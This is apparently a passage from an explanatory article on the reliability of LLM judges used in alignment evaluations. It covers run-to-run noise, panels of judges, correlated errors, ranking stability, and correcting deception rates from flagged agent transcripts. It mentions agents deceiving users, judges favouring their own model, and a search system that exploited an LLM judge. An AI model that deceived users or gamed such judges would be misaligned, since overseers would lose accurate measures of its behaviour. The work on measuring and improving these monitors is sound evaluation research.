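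Roytburg and colleagues used older and mostly smaller models, and found that self-preference tended to persist in the larger ones, so their result is compatible with the large differences for the GPT models in 2026. But it shows that developers shouldn't attribute every vote for a judge's own bad answer to self-preference. If a judge passes its own model's false report about the invoices, the developer could show it an equally false report by another model. If the judge passes that one too, it is probably just bad at spotting false reports.

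## Whether repeated runs or more judges help

Repeated runs remove only errors that vary from run to run, so running a judge five times will not make it better at spotting false reports. Adding judges helps only with errors that they don't share. Whether either is worth the expense depends on how much of the error varies between runs or between judges.

### One grader, several attempts

Some of the difference between two indexers would also appear if one of them indexed the same text twice. Hurwitz (1969) set out to measure both kinds of difference in *A study of indexer consistency*. Indexers redid book chapters that they had indexed four to six months earlier, and also chapters that a colleague with a similar background had indexed. An ordinary consistency study can't separate the two because each indexer does the work only once.

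People who judge relevance are not very consistent with themselves. Saracevic describes a 1964 study by Resnick and Savage in which 46 technical professionals judged which of 34 reports and patent disclosures were relevant to their own interests, then judged them again a month later. Those who read the full documents matched their earlier judgments 54 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for those who saw abstracts, 63 percent for titles and 70 percent for citations. Each group had only about a dozen people, so the differences may be due to chance.

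How bad 54 percent is depends on whether it counts documents that a person rejected both times. If it does, it is hardly better than tossing a coin. If it leaves them out, as overlap figures do, a person who accepted half the documents each time would have given the same verdict on about 70 percent of all the documents. Some changes of verdict may not have been errors, since people's interests can shift in a month.

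A model judge's verdicts vary between runs mainly because language models choose their words partly at random. Developers control the degree of randomness with a setting called temperature. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. When the judges decided whether summaries were faithful to news articles, Krippendorff's alpha between a judge's own runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3 32B. On MT-Bench, the figures were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, respectively.

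Taking the majority verdict of three runs helped a little. The table shows the judge's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful summaries it labelled correctly and the share of unfaithful summaries it labelled correctly.

| Judge | One run | Majority of three | Random choice turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 version | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
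| Qwen3 32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Turning off random sampling made each judge give the same answer on every run but did not make it more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning it off hurts accuracy, though the losses are under one point.

### How many runs are enough

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6 percent of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair. For each judge, this rate was 6 percent or less for about half the pairs and above 20 percent for eight. The order of the answers varied at random between runs, so position bias probably caused some of these changes. At temperature zero, the average rate fell from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini.

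A single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6 percent of the time. Three runs raised this to about 90 percent, and 11 runs to 95 percent. These averages include many pairs on which the judges' verdicts hardly changed between runs. The 15 least stable pairs needed 15 runs to reach 90 percent and did not reach 95 percent even with 50.

Probability explains the difference. If a judge prefers one answer in 80 percent of runs, the majority of 11 runs will favour that answer 99 percent of the time. If it prefers the answer in only 60 percent of runs, the majority of 11 will favour it 75 percent of the time, and reaching 95 percent takes about 65 runs. Few developers would want to pay for 65 runs to learn which answer a judge slightly prefers, and reporting the 60 percent would be cheaper and more informative.

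Yagubyan calls verdicts that differ from the 50-run majority "incorrect", but that majority is only the judge's most frequent verdict, which can itself be wrong. If a judge gets an item wrong in 80 percent of runs, the majority verdict of 11 runs will be wrong 99 percent of the time.

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, object to relying on a fixed random seed because it reproduces one random draw without showing whether that draw was typical. They ran three judges 100 times on the same questions, changing only the seed, and calculated the agreement between the judges in each round. Agreement ranged from 0.167 to 1.00, which they call drastic, but half of the rounds fell between 0.395 and 0.469. Ordinary randomness can hardly explain a value as far outside that range as 1.00, so it may have another cause, such as a round with few usable answers.

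They propose measuring a judge's reliability with McDonald's omega, a statistic from psychological testing. It assumes that every run reflects the same underlying judgment plus noise. If λ is how strongly a run reflects that judgment, θ is the variance of the run's noise, and the noise in different runs is unrelated, then:

ω = (sum of λ)² / [(sum of λ)² + sum of θ]

Omega describes the combined result of all the runs, so it rises with their number. If all runs are equally good and any two correlate at ρ, omega for n runs is nρ/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With 100 runs that correlate at 0.3, omega is 0.98, but a developer who runs the judge once will get labels with a reliability of 0.3.

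### Finding out what to repeat

A small crossed study, in which every judge grades every item more than once, can show whether more runs or more judges would help. Suppose two judges score three transcripts for dishonesty, twice each.

| Transcript | Judge A, run 1 | Judge A, run 2 | Judge B, run 1 | Judge B, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 9 |

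The aim is to split the variance of the scores into components, one for each source.

Two of the six pairs of runs differ, and each of those has a variance of 2. The average variance over all six pairs is 0.67.

Judge B's average score over two runs is higher than judge A's by 0, 4 and 2 points on the three transcripts. These gaps have a variance of 4. Each gap involves two judges' averages, so half of that variance, 2, comes from each judge. Run-to-run noise accounts for 0.33 of the 2, and the remaining 1.67 is due to the judges' disagreement about particular transcripts.

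**Harshness.** The judges' overall averages are 4 and 6, which have a variance of 2. The two components above account for 0.67, leaving 1.33.

The transcripts' averages are 3, 5 and 7, with a variance of 4. Disagreement and noise account for 1 of that 4, and real differences between transcripts account for the other 3.

With m judges and r runs per judge, the error variance that affects the ranking of transcripts is:

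error = 1.67/m + 0.67/(m × r)

Reliability is then 3/(3 + error). Harshness doesn't appear in this formula because it shifts all of a judge's scores equally. If the developers flag every score above a fixed cutoff, they should add 1.33/m to the error.

| Design | Calls per transcript | Error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, one run | 1 | 2.33 | 0.56 |
| One judge, four runs | 4 | 1.83 | 0.62 |
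| Two judges, two runs each | 4 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Four judges, one run each | 4 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

The second run is still useful in the pilot study, because without it the developers couldn't distinguish run-to-run noise from disagreement between judges about particular transcripts. Once they know the noise is small, they can spend the money on more judges instead of repeated runs. A real pilot needs far more than three transcripts and two judges to give trustworthy estimates of the variance components.

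Prompts can be treated the same way, as another source of variance. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) demonstrates this with simulated scores for 120 requests by learners of English, using three models, four wordings of the prompt and five runs. Alpha between runs of the same model and prompt was 0.91 to 0.94, but the reliability of a single score was only 0.74 when the choice of model and prompt counted as a source of error. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while two models with two prompts each raised it to 0.88 with four calls instead of five. The wordings have to express the same rubric, since a prompt that adds a criterion measures something else.

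Kishore chose the size of each component before generating the scores, so the example shows how the method works, not how real judges behave. Yagubyan found a similar pattern with two real judges. Rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, and switching judges changed it in 7 of 29. But in *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which compared three types of prompt, neither prompts nor their interaction with models accounted for much of the variance. Developers therefore need to measure the components for their own task.

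The calculation also depends on what the developers want to claim. If they will always use the same three models and say so, the models' disagreements about particular items count as part of what the panel measures, not as error. In Kishore's example, counting them this way raises the reliability of the design with all four prompts and one run from 0.93 to 0.98. The higher figure can't be used to infer what a fourth model would have decided.

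When judges compare AI systems, some may favour one system's answers across the whole test. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that this kind of error can be reduced only by adding judges, not by adding test items. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* likewise warns that a longer test doesn't fix disagreement among raters.

Shared bias raises these reliability figures. Kishore built a preference for long answers into the simulated models, which increased the variance that the method attributed to real differences between answers. Only a separate comparison of the models' scores with human scores and answer length revealed the bias.

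### What a group accepts

Before anyone built a panel of model judges, Zunde and Dexter concluded that the information gained by adding indexers follows a pattern like Bradford's law. Under that law, a few journals contain many of the articles on a subject, and finding each further batch takes several times as many journals. By analogy, the first few indexers find many of the terms, and each further batch of terms takes many more indexers.

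In *Exhaustivity and specifity of indexing*, Kwasnik (2006) quotes a colleague's counts from a test with seven indexers, which show a similar pattern. The indexers used 54 different terms in total. Of these, 20 were each used by only one indexer, and just seven were used by all seven indexers. Five of those seven terms were check tags. The full counts can be used to calculate what a smaller group would have produced on average.

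| Number of indexers | Terms that at least one used | Terms that all used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 38.4 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 47.8 | 7.4 |
| 7 | 54.0 | 7.0 |

The second indexer adds about ten new terms, and the seventh adds about three. The set of terms that all the indexers used shrinks fastest at the start, and the terms left in it are mostly routine.

Saracevic found that overlap in relevance judgments also shrinks with each judge added, however high it is between two judges. The lowest figure in that review is 3.5 percent, from a 1990 study in which three groups of searchers all found only 53 of 1,525 relevant articles. The groups searched separately, so an article could drop out because one group never came across it. But even with good judges, the set that everyone accepts can never grow when another judge joins, so a low figure for a large panel is not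 comparable with a figure for two judges.

Developers can combine a panel's flags by intersection (flag a transcript only if every judge does), by union (flag it if any judge does) or by majority vote. Suppose 20 of 200 transcripts are deceptive, and three judges each have a detection rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. If their errors are independent, the expected results are as follows.

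| Rule | Deceptive transcripts flagged | Honest transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 16 | 18 |
| Intersection | 10 | 0 |
| Majority | 18 | 5 |
| Union | 20 | 49 |

The majority vote improves on a single judge in both columns. The union may still be better when a person will read every flagged transcript, since it misses almost nothing. The intersection suits a developer who wants a small set of clear examples and doesn't need to know how common deception is.

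Majority voting makes detection worse when each judge misses most of the invalid outputs. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from a centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that judges recognised more than 96 percent of valid outputs but less than 25 percent of invalid ones. If three such judges each caught 25 percent of invalid outputs independently, a majority vote would catch only 16 percent, while rejecting any output that at least one judge rejected would catch 58 percent. The centre proposes a "minority veto", which lets a few objecting judges overrule the rest.

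AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* reports that, in a test on feedback about faulty Python programs, correcting the bias with human labels worked better than any vote. The correction reduced the maximum error to 1.2 percent, half that of the best panel. The labels took about 200 hours of human work.

### How many independent judges a panel is worth

The figures for three judges assumed independent errors. To find out how far real judges depart from this, researchers record a 1 for each item a judge gets wrong and a 0 for each item it gets right, then correlate these records between judges. If every pair of n judges has an error correlation of r, the variance of their average error is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be with independent errors. The effective number of judges is therefore:

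effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges with r = 0.5 are equivalent to 9/5, or 1.8, independent judges. Adding more judges can't raise this number above 1/r, which is 2.

Errors are usually most correlated across repeated runs of one judge. Yang and colleagues formed juries from repeated runs on LLMBar's tricky answer pairs, using a fairly high temperature so that the verdicts could vary. The error correlation was 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax judges. At a correlation of 0.95, five runs are equivalent to 1.04 independent verdicts, and at 0.7 they are equivalent to 1.3. The smallest Qwen judge was right on 46.3 percent of pairs with one run, 47.5 percent with three and 48.2 percent with five.

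That judge nearly always got the same pairs right and the same pairs wrong. It was wrong more than half the time, so if its errors had been independent, voting would have lowered its accuracy, and a majority of five votes would have been right on only 43 percent of pairs. When Yang and colleagues allowed for this consistency by giving each pair its own chance of a correct verdict, their predictions of jury accuracy on LLMBar were typically off by 0.8 points instead of 7.8. Juries of different models did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

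Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on three sets of language-reasoning questions. One hundred people had labelled each question, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. On the first set, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The equivalents for the other two sets were 2.35 and 2.48. The comparable figures for people were between 4.0 and 5.8.

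| Question set | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Kohli's panel did no better overall than its best member, and neither did the jury that assessed replies to users with signs of psychosis. But to use the best judge alone, a developer has to know which one it is, and Kohli's best judge on MNLI was not the best on SNLI. The average judge was right on 67.5 percent of MNLI questions, so the panel gained 4.5 points over a judge picked at random. *SLR-Eval*'s panel of nine verdicts gained only about one point over a single verdict.

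Unanimity was also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seemed. The nine judges all gave the same answer to 319 MNLI questions, and 90.9 percent of those answers were correct. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. However, Kohli deliberately included many questions that had divided people. If 45 people chose one answer and 40 chose another, nine judges who all choose the second may share a defensible reading rather than an error.

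A high effective number doesn't make a panel accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared several panels on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. The open-weight judges were small models.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open-weight judges | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
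| Six leading judges and five open-weight ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three leading models had the best result, although they were worth only 1.41 independent judges. Adding weaker judges raised the effective number of independent judges, both because their errors were different and because the panel was larger. On 300 pairs about safety, however, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel scored 71.3 percent and those three scored 68.0. Mixing judges of different strengths therefore seems most useful when no judge is clearly good at the task. Mixing companies did little, since leading judges from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did.

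The effective number matters more directly in tests of statistical significance. Ten judges who vote on 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but not 1,000 independent observations. In one category of RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found that treating the votes as independent produced a significant difference in 28 percent of resampled tests where a test with one observation per pair did not.

Errors in the gold standard could explain part of the high correlation among the leading models. Suppose 4 percent of the labels were wrong, and three judges each independently misjudged 4 percent of the pairs. Each judge would appear to be 92 percent accurate, and their errors would seem to correlate at 0.46, because all three would usually contradict the same wrong labels. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10 percent of the labels hardly changed the correlation, but they report this for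 the open-weight judges, whose own mistakes are so common that extra label errors make little difference. To find out how much of the 0.56 correlation comes from mistakes the judges share, someone would have to reread the pairs on which all three leading models contradicted the label.

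## Whether disagreement changes the result of an evaluation

Rereading disputed items is worth the effort only if better labels would change somebody's conclusion, and they often wouldn't change a ranking of search systems. *Relevance assessments and retrieval system evaluation* (Lesk and Salton, 1968) provides early evidence of this. According to Saracevic, eight people wrote 48 queries for a collection of 1,268 abstracts and judged which abstracts were relevant to their own queries. Each then judged six queries that somebody else had written. Agreement between the two sets of judgments was 30 percent, about as low as that of Gull's teams.

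Lesk and Salton scored three search methods against four sets of judgments: the query authors' own, those of a second person, the abstracts both people accepted, and the abstracts either accepted. The methods ranked in the same order every time.

Three methods can be ranked in only six orders, so this was a fairly easy test to pass. Later researchers made it harder. In 1970, Cleverdon had three aerodynamics experts rejudge documents for 42 of the Cranfield questions and compared the rankings of 19 indexing languages. Kazhdan (1979) compared one expert's judgments with those of a group of thirty. Burgin (1992) used four sets of judgments on papers about cystic fibrosis, and Wallis and Thom (1996) rejudged part of a computer science collection.

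*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) reports the largest of these experiments. It used results from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual event where research groups run their search systems on the same documents and queries. For TREC-4, two more assessors rejudged up to 400 documents per query. For TREC-6, people at another institution judged more than 13,000 documents. The table is based on Saracevic's summary.

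| Experiment | Queries | Methods ranked | Agreement between judges | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesk and Salton | 48 | 3 | 30% | None |
| Cleverdon | 42 | 19 | Not given | Rank correlations of 0.92, 0.92 and 0.94 |
| Kazhdan | 60 | 7 | Not given | One change |
| Burgin | 100 | 6 | 40% | None noticeable on average |
| Wallis and Thom | 7 | 2 | 48% | Order changed |
| Voorhees, TREC-4 | 49 | 33 | 30% | Occasional swaps |
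| Voorhees, TREC-6 | 50 | 74 | 33% | Occasional swaps |

Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, give the correlation between rankings in Voorhees's work as 0.89. This is Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of systems at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

If there are no ties, the share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ)/2. A τ of 0.89 therefore means that changing the assessors reversed about one in 18 pairs of systems.

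### Why averaging protects a ranking

The same assessor judges all the systems in such a test, so strictness alone need not change their ranking. The ranking is also more stable because assessors tend to agree about the documents near the top of the results, which count most in many scores.

An assessor can change the ranking of systems if their judgments happen to favour one system over another. This happens easily on a single query, where accepting or rejecting one document may decide which system did better. But if the assessor's judgments favour system A on one query and system B on the next, the effects mostly cancel in the average.

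Suppose A is truly better than B by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the choice of assessor shifts the measured gap on each query by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.10. Over n queries, the average shift has a standard deviation of 0.10/√n. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, the chance that the wrong system wins is as follows.

| Queries | True gap of 0.03 | True gap of 0.005 |
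|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 48% |
| 7 | 21% | 45% |
| 50 | 2% | 36% |

Fifty queries are more than enough for the larger gap but far too few for the smaller one. Burgin's results fit this pattern, since the judgment sets made no noticeable difference to the average over 100 queries but made many noticeable differences on individual queries. Wallis and Thom's results also fit, as they had only seven queries and two methods with similar scores.

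More queries don't help if the assessor's judgments favour the same system every time, or if the definition of relevance changes. In a 2001 experiment that Saracevic describes, Voorhees had assessors mark web pages as relevant or highly relevant. The systems best at finding highly relevant pages were not the ones best at finding relevant pages in general. The two rankings measure different things, so there was no particular reason for them to match, though Saracevic counts the mismatch as an exception to the stability of rankings. A developer who narrows "deception" from any misleading statement to deliberate lies could likewise change which model looks worst, even with a perfect judge.

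Harter (1996), in *Variations in relevance assessments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness*, called the effects of disagreement "almost completely unstudied". According to Saracevic, he also mostly dismissed the early experiments because they ignored what affects real users. The first complaint was fair, since Saracevic could find only seven relevant studies even in 2008. The second is about validity, since real users might prefer a different system even if several judges standing in for them produce the same ranking.

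Parry and colleagues repeated Voorhees's experiment under modern conditions, with short passages, four grades of relevance and queries with no explanation of what the searcher wanted. Eight retrieval researchers rejudged results from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, with two judging each query. Agreement was 15 percent, half the level in the older studies, but tau was 0.897.

But some systems fell sharply under the new judgments, particularly commercial language models and systems trained on their output. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development against the same test collection have fitted some systems to the original assessors' opinions. They also scored people as if they were search systems and put a reasonable upper limit on scores at about 0.81. The best systems already score between 0.78 and 0.80, so the original judgments can no longer meaningfully separate them from people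 or, presumably, from each other.

### Rankings from model judges

Researchers have since run the same test with model judges in place of the second assessor. Saha and colleagues summarise earlier studies as reporting correlations of 0.8 or more between rankings based on model judgments and rankings based on human judgments.

Language model judges agree with human assessors much less on individual documents than on how systems rank. Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, examined UMBRELA, a judge that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, on five TREC test sets. Its kappa with human assessors on individual documents was 0.42 to 0.50. Kendall's tau between the system rankings was 0.85 to 0.95 when a system's score took account of all the relevant documents, and 0.77 to 0.87 when it depended only on the position of the first relevant one.

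A judge with a higher kappa doesn't always rank systems better. On the 2023 test set, a rival judge had a lower kappa than UMBRELA (0.394 versus 0.418) but a higher tau on the first of these scores (0.909 versus 0.849). The rival may have made more mistakes that affected all systems equally.

An LLM grader's ranking can correlate well with the human ranking overall but disagree with it about the best systems. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, re-examined UMBRELA's ranking of 75 entries in a 2024 TREC test. Tau was 0.89 over all 75 entries but 0.51 among the 20 that people ranked highest, which means that UMBRELA reversed the human order for about a quarter of the pairs in that top 20. The entry UMBRELA ranked first came fifth in the human ranking.

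Bad systems dominate the overall figure, and they are easy to tell from good ones. Only 190 of the 2,775 pairs compare two systems in the top 20. But those pairs matter most, because people usually run an evaluation to find out whether a new system beats the best existing ones.

The judge's errors only partly explain the 0.51. Close competitors are hard for any assessor to rank, and people had judged only 27 of the queries. Clarke and Dietz also don't report how well a second group of people would have reproduced the human order. By the reasoning in the table of gaps and queries, a second group might not have reproduced it very well.

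More worryingly, a system that Clarke's team had entered to exploit the judge ranked fifth with UMBRELA's labels but 28th with human labels. It used a language model's relevance judgments to order its results. Clarke and Dietz also simulated every system ordering its results by UMBRELA's labels. Tau among the top 20 systems fell to 0.44, and twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels.

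Adding more queries wouldn't remove this kind of error. Self-preference can have a similar effect, as can training a model with the judge that will later evaluate it. In the simulation, using UMBRELA's labels as part of the search system also improved the results by human standards, but it made UMBRELA a poor way to measure that improvement.

### When one person is the alternative

A model judge can look rather good when compared with a single human assessor. For *NORMASTCU*, Fernandes, de Castro and colleagues (2026) had four experts judge 812 pairs of queries and legal documents from Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts, then averaged the experts' labels to rank 15 search systems. The table gives the tau between this reference ranking and the rankings from each of six model judges (three models with two prompts each) and each expert alone.

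| How the systems were scored | Model judges | Single experts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top ten results that are relevant | 0.79 to 0.87 | 0.67 to 0.90 |
| Share of all relevant documents in the top ten | 0.77 to 0.85 | 0.16 to 0.92 |
| Relevance, with more weight on higher positions | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.54 to 0.94 |
| Position of the first relevant document | 0.83 to 0.94 | 0.77 to 0.92 |

The experts had an advantage because their labels were part of the reference, but two of them still produced very different rankings. Those two left about 90 and 100 pairs unjudged, which probably explains some of the difference. The test was also hard because eight of the 15 systems were versions of the same method.

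Following Voorhees, Fernandes and colleagues treat two rankings as practically equivalent if their tau is 0.9 or more. They recommend model judges for the two scores that depend on position and advise against them for the other two. But UMBRELA did worse on the score based on the position of the first relevant document than on the broader score, so the safest measure seems to depend on the collection.

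Fernandes and Pereira (2026) later used some of the same documents in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* to test Jev, a model that picks from fixed answers instead of writing text. Its labels exactly matched the reference labels on 53 to 65 percent of items in four collections. In the two collections where they ranked systems, tau was 0.90 to 0.93. They also cite earlier work in which the correlation was weaker on individual topics, as Burgin had found with people.

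### Why a published rate has less protection

The same NormasTCU labels would give a very inaccurate estimate of how many documents were relevant. One judge, the Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4 with a prompt that asked for reasons, reached a tau of 0.92 or more on both position-based scores. It labelled 74 percent of the pairs at least partly relevant, compared with 37 percent in the reference labels and no more than 43 percent for any single expert. The extra relevant labels hardly affected the ranking because they raised every system's scores.

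In the slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees says that comparisons between systems are stable, but absolute scores change with the assessor and mean little by themselves. Retrieval researchers can accept this because they mostly want to know which system is better.

Alignment evaluations often report the absolute rate at which a model shows a behaviour, or compare that rate with a threshold for releasing the model. A harsh judge raises this rate directly, whereas in a comparison of two systems the harshness can cancel out. The behaviour is also often rare, so even a small false-alarm rate can account for a large share of the reported figure.

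Suppose developers collect 10,000 transcripts of agents doing tasks like the invoice check, and 100 of the transcripts are deceptive, a prevalence of 1 percent. A judge with a detection rate of 90 percent flags 90 of the 100. With a false-alarm rate of 3 percent, it also flags 297 of the 9,900 honest transcripts. The developers publish a deception rate of 3.87 percent, nearly four times the true rate.

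The next table keeps the same judge and changes only the prevalence.

| True prevalence | Reported rate | Flags that are correct | Labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.87% | 23% | 96.9% |
| 5% | 7.35% | 61% | 96.7% |
| 20% | 20.4% | 88% | 95.6% |
| 50% | 46.5% | 97% | 93.5% |

The judge labels the largest share of transcripts correctly in the top row, but its reported rate is also the most misleading there. Misses and false alarms cancel only when they are equal in number, which for this judge happens at a prevalence of about 23 percent. At 1 percent, there are 99 honest transcripts for every deceptive one, so false alarms far outnumber misses. Collecting more transcripts doesn't help, because the reported rate converges on 3.87 percent instead of 1 percent.

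Developers might promise not to release a model that deceives people more than 2 percent of the time. If the judge overcounted deception, they could hold back a model that met this standard. A lenient judge that caught half of the deceptive answers and raised no false alarms would report a true rate of 3 percent as 1.5 percent, and the developers could release a model that failed the standard.

Like rankings, comparisons between two models are partly protected from the judge's errors, provided its error rates are the same for both. If a second model deceives people 2 percent of the time, twice as often as the first, the original judge reports 4.74 percent. The models come out in the right order, but the reported rate for the second is less than a quarter higher than for the first.

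But if the second model writes tidier logs, the judge's false-alarm rate on its honest transcripts might be 2 percent instead of 3. The reported rate would then be 3.76 percent, and the second model would look slightly more honest than the first even though it deceives people twice as often.

### Correcting the rate

Developers who know a judge's error rates can work back to the true prevalence. Let p be the prevalence, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The judge flags a share d of the deceptive transcripts and a share f of the honest ones:

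reported rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f = f + p(d − f)

Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by d − f gives:

p = (reported rate − f) / (d − f)

In the example, this is (3.87 − 3)/(90 − 3), or 1 percent. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction is accurate only if the estimate of f, the false-alarm rate, is accurate. If the developers believed the rate was 2 percent, they would calculate (3.87 − 2)/(90 − 2), or 2.1 percent, which is about twice the true figure and just over their limit. If they believed it was 4 percent, the result would be slightly below zero. A mistake about the detection rate matters much less here. Using 80 percent instead of 90 changes the result only from 1.0 to 1.1 percent.

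To estimate the two rates, developers need transcripts that people have labelled, and they should carry the uncertainty in those estimates through to the final figure. If the samples are separate and reasonably large, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately:

√[Var(reported rate) + (1 − p)² Var(f) + p² Var(d)] / (d − f)

Var(f) and Var(d) are the sampling variances of the estimated error rates. When p is small, Var(f) gets almost full weight and Var(d) gets almost none.

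Suppose people label 1,000 honest transcripts, of which the judge flags 30, and 100 deceptive ones, of which it flags 90. The corrected rate is 1.0 percent, with a 95 percent interval of plus or minus 1.3 points, so the developers could say only that the true rate is between zero and 2.3 percent. Without a correction, the usual interval would be much narrower, from 3.5 to 4.2 percent, but it wouldn't contain the true rate. Labelling 10,000 honest transcripts would narrow the corrected interval to between 0.4 and 1.6 percent.

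The 40 transcripts that Gupta and colleagues labelled for Bloom would be far too few to estimate a judge's false-alarm rate precisely. Even if all 40 had been harmless and the judge had flagged none of them, its true rate could still have been almost 9 percent.

For rare behaviour, it is usually better to have people read the transcripts the judge flagged. In the example, they would read all 387 and confirm 90. To check what the judge missed, they would then read a random 1,000 of the 9,613 transcripts it cleared. On average they would find about one more deceptive transcript, which suggests that the judge missed about ten of the 9,613. The estimate is again 1.0 percent, but the 95 percent interval for this batch runs from 0.9 to 1.4 percent. This takes 1,387 readings, not many more than the 1,100 that gave an interval from zero to 2.3 percent.

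Reading the flags also avoids the formula's assumption that the judge errs at the same rates on the labelled sample as on the full set. Developers might violate this assumption without noticing. If they took their honest examples from short, uneventful tasks, the judge might flag 2 percent of those but 3 percent of the messier transcripts in the real test. That difference would lead them to the figure of 2.1 percent.

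Both methods treat the human labels as correct, as AICET did when it corrected its judges. But it is easier to determine whether feedback on a Python program is right than whether an agent meant to mislead. If many transcripts have more than one defensible label, reporting a range like the one Nakamura and colleagues propose would be more honest than reporting a single corrected rate.

### Rubrics that require every criterion

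Errors can also multiply within a single label. *Automatic Indexing*, by Mary Elizabeth Stevens of the US National Bureau of Standards, describes this problem for a searcher who combines three index terms. In the example, each term has a 50 percent chance of having been assigned by another indexer to a document the searcher would want. If the three chances are independent, the search finds only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent, of those documents. Stevens cites a similar calculation for wrongly added terms. If half the uses of each term are wrong, only one in eight of the documents found should have all three terms.

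Stevens reports 700 simulated three-term searches on about 20 documents, and they did somewhat better than independence would predict. When somebody else had done the indexing, a searcher found 58.4 percent of the wanted documents with one term and 26.4 percent with three. If matches on the three terms were independent, the searcher would have found only 19.9 percent (58.4 percent cubed). An indexer who assigned one of the searcher's terms was evidently more likely to assign the others, perhaps because the two understood the document the same way.

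Rubrics for model judges often require several criteria to be met together, like a search that requires three terms. For example, a rubric might count a transcript as deceptive only if the agent made a false statement, had reason to doubt it, and misled the user about something important. If a judge recognises each criterion in 90 percent of the cases that meet it, and its errors are independent, it will recognise all three in 73 percent of the transcripts that meet all three. With five criteria, this falls to 59 percent. At 80 percent per criterion, the figures are 51 percent for three criteria and 33 percent for five.

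The errors are probably not independent, so the detection rate would fall less. A judge that overlooks the line where the invoice agent stopped checking may judge all three criteria wrongly, but those three errors result in only one missed transcript. If all its errors coincided in this way, the detection rate would stay at 90 percent.

Requiring a transcript to meet every criterion also reduces false alarms, which may matter more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the three-part rubric lowers the detection rate from 90 to 73 percent and the false-alarm rate from 3 to 0.5 percent. If 1 percent of transcripts are deceptive, the reported rate falls from 3.87 to 1.2 percent, which is much closer to the truth even though the judge now misses over a quarter of the deceptive transcripts. If 20 percent are deceptive, the reported rate falls from 20.4 to 15 percent, which is further from the truth.

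A rubric that flags a transcript if it meets any one of several criteria has the opposite problem. With ten criteria and an independent false-alarm rate of 3 percent on each, the judge would flag 26 percent of harmless transcripts. In either case, developers need to measure the error rates of the final label, because they can be high even when the error rates for each criterion are low.

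## Whether a judge's confidence can be trusted

Error rates show how many of a judge's verdicts are likely to be wrong, but not which ones. If the judge gives its confidence in each verdict, developers can accept the high-confidence verdicts and have people read the transcripts for the rest. This works only if the judge tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

Calibration is the match between a judge's confidence and how often it is right. If a judge is well calibrated, about 80 percent of the verdicts it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the verdicts:

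ECE = sum of (bin's share of verdicts) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts on agents like the one that checked the invoices. It gives 60 of them with 95 percent confidence, and 48 of those (80 percent) are right. It gives the other 40 with 70 percent confidence, and 26 of those (65 percent) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.11.

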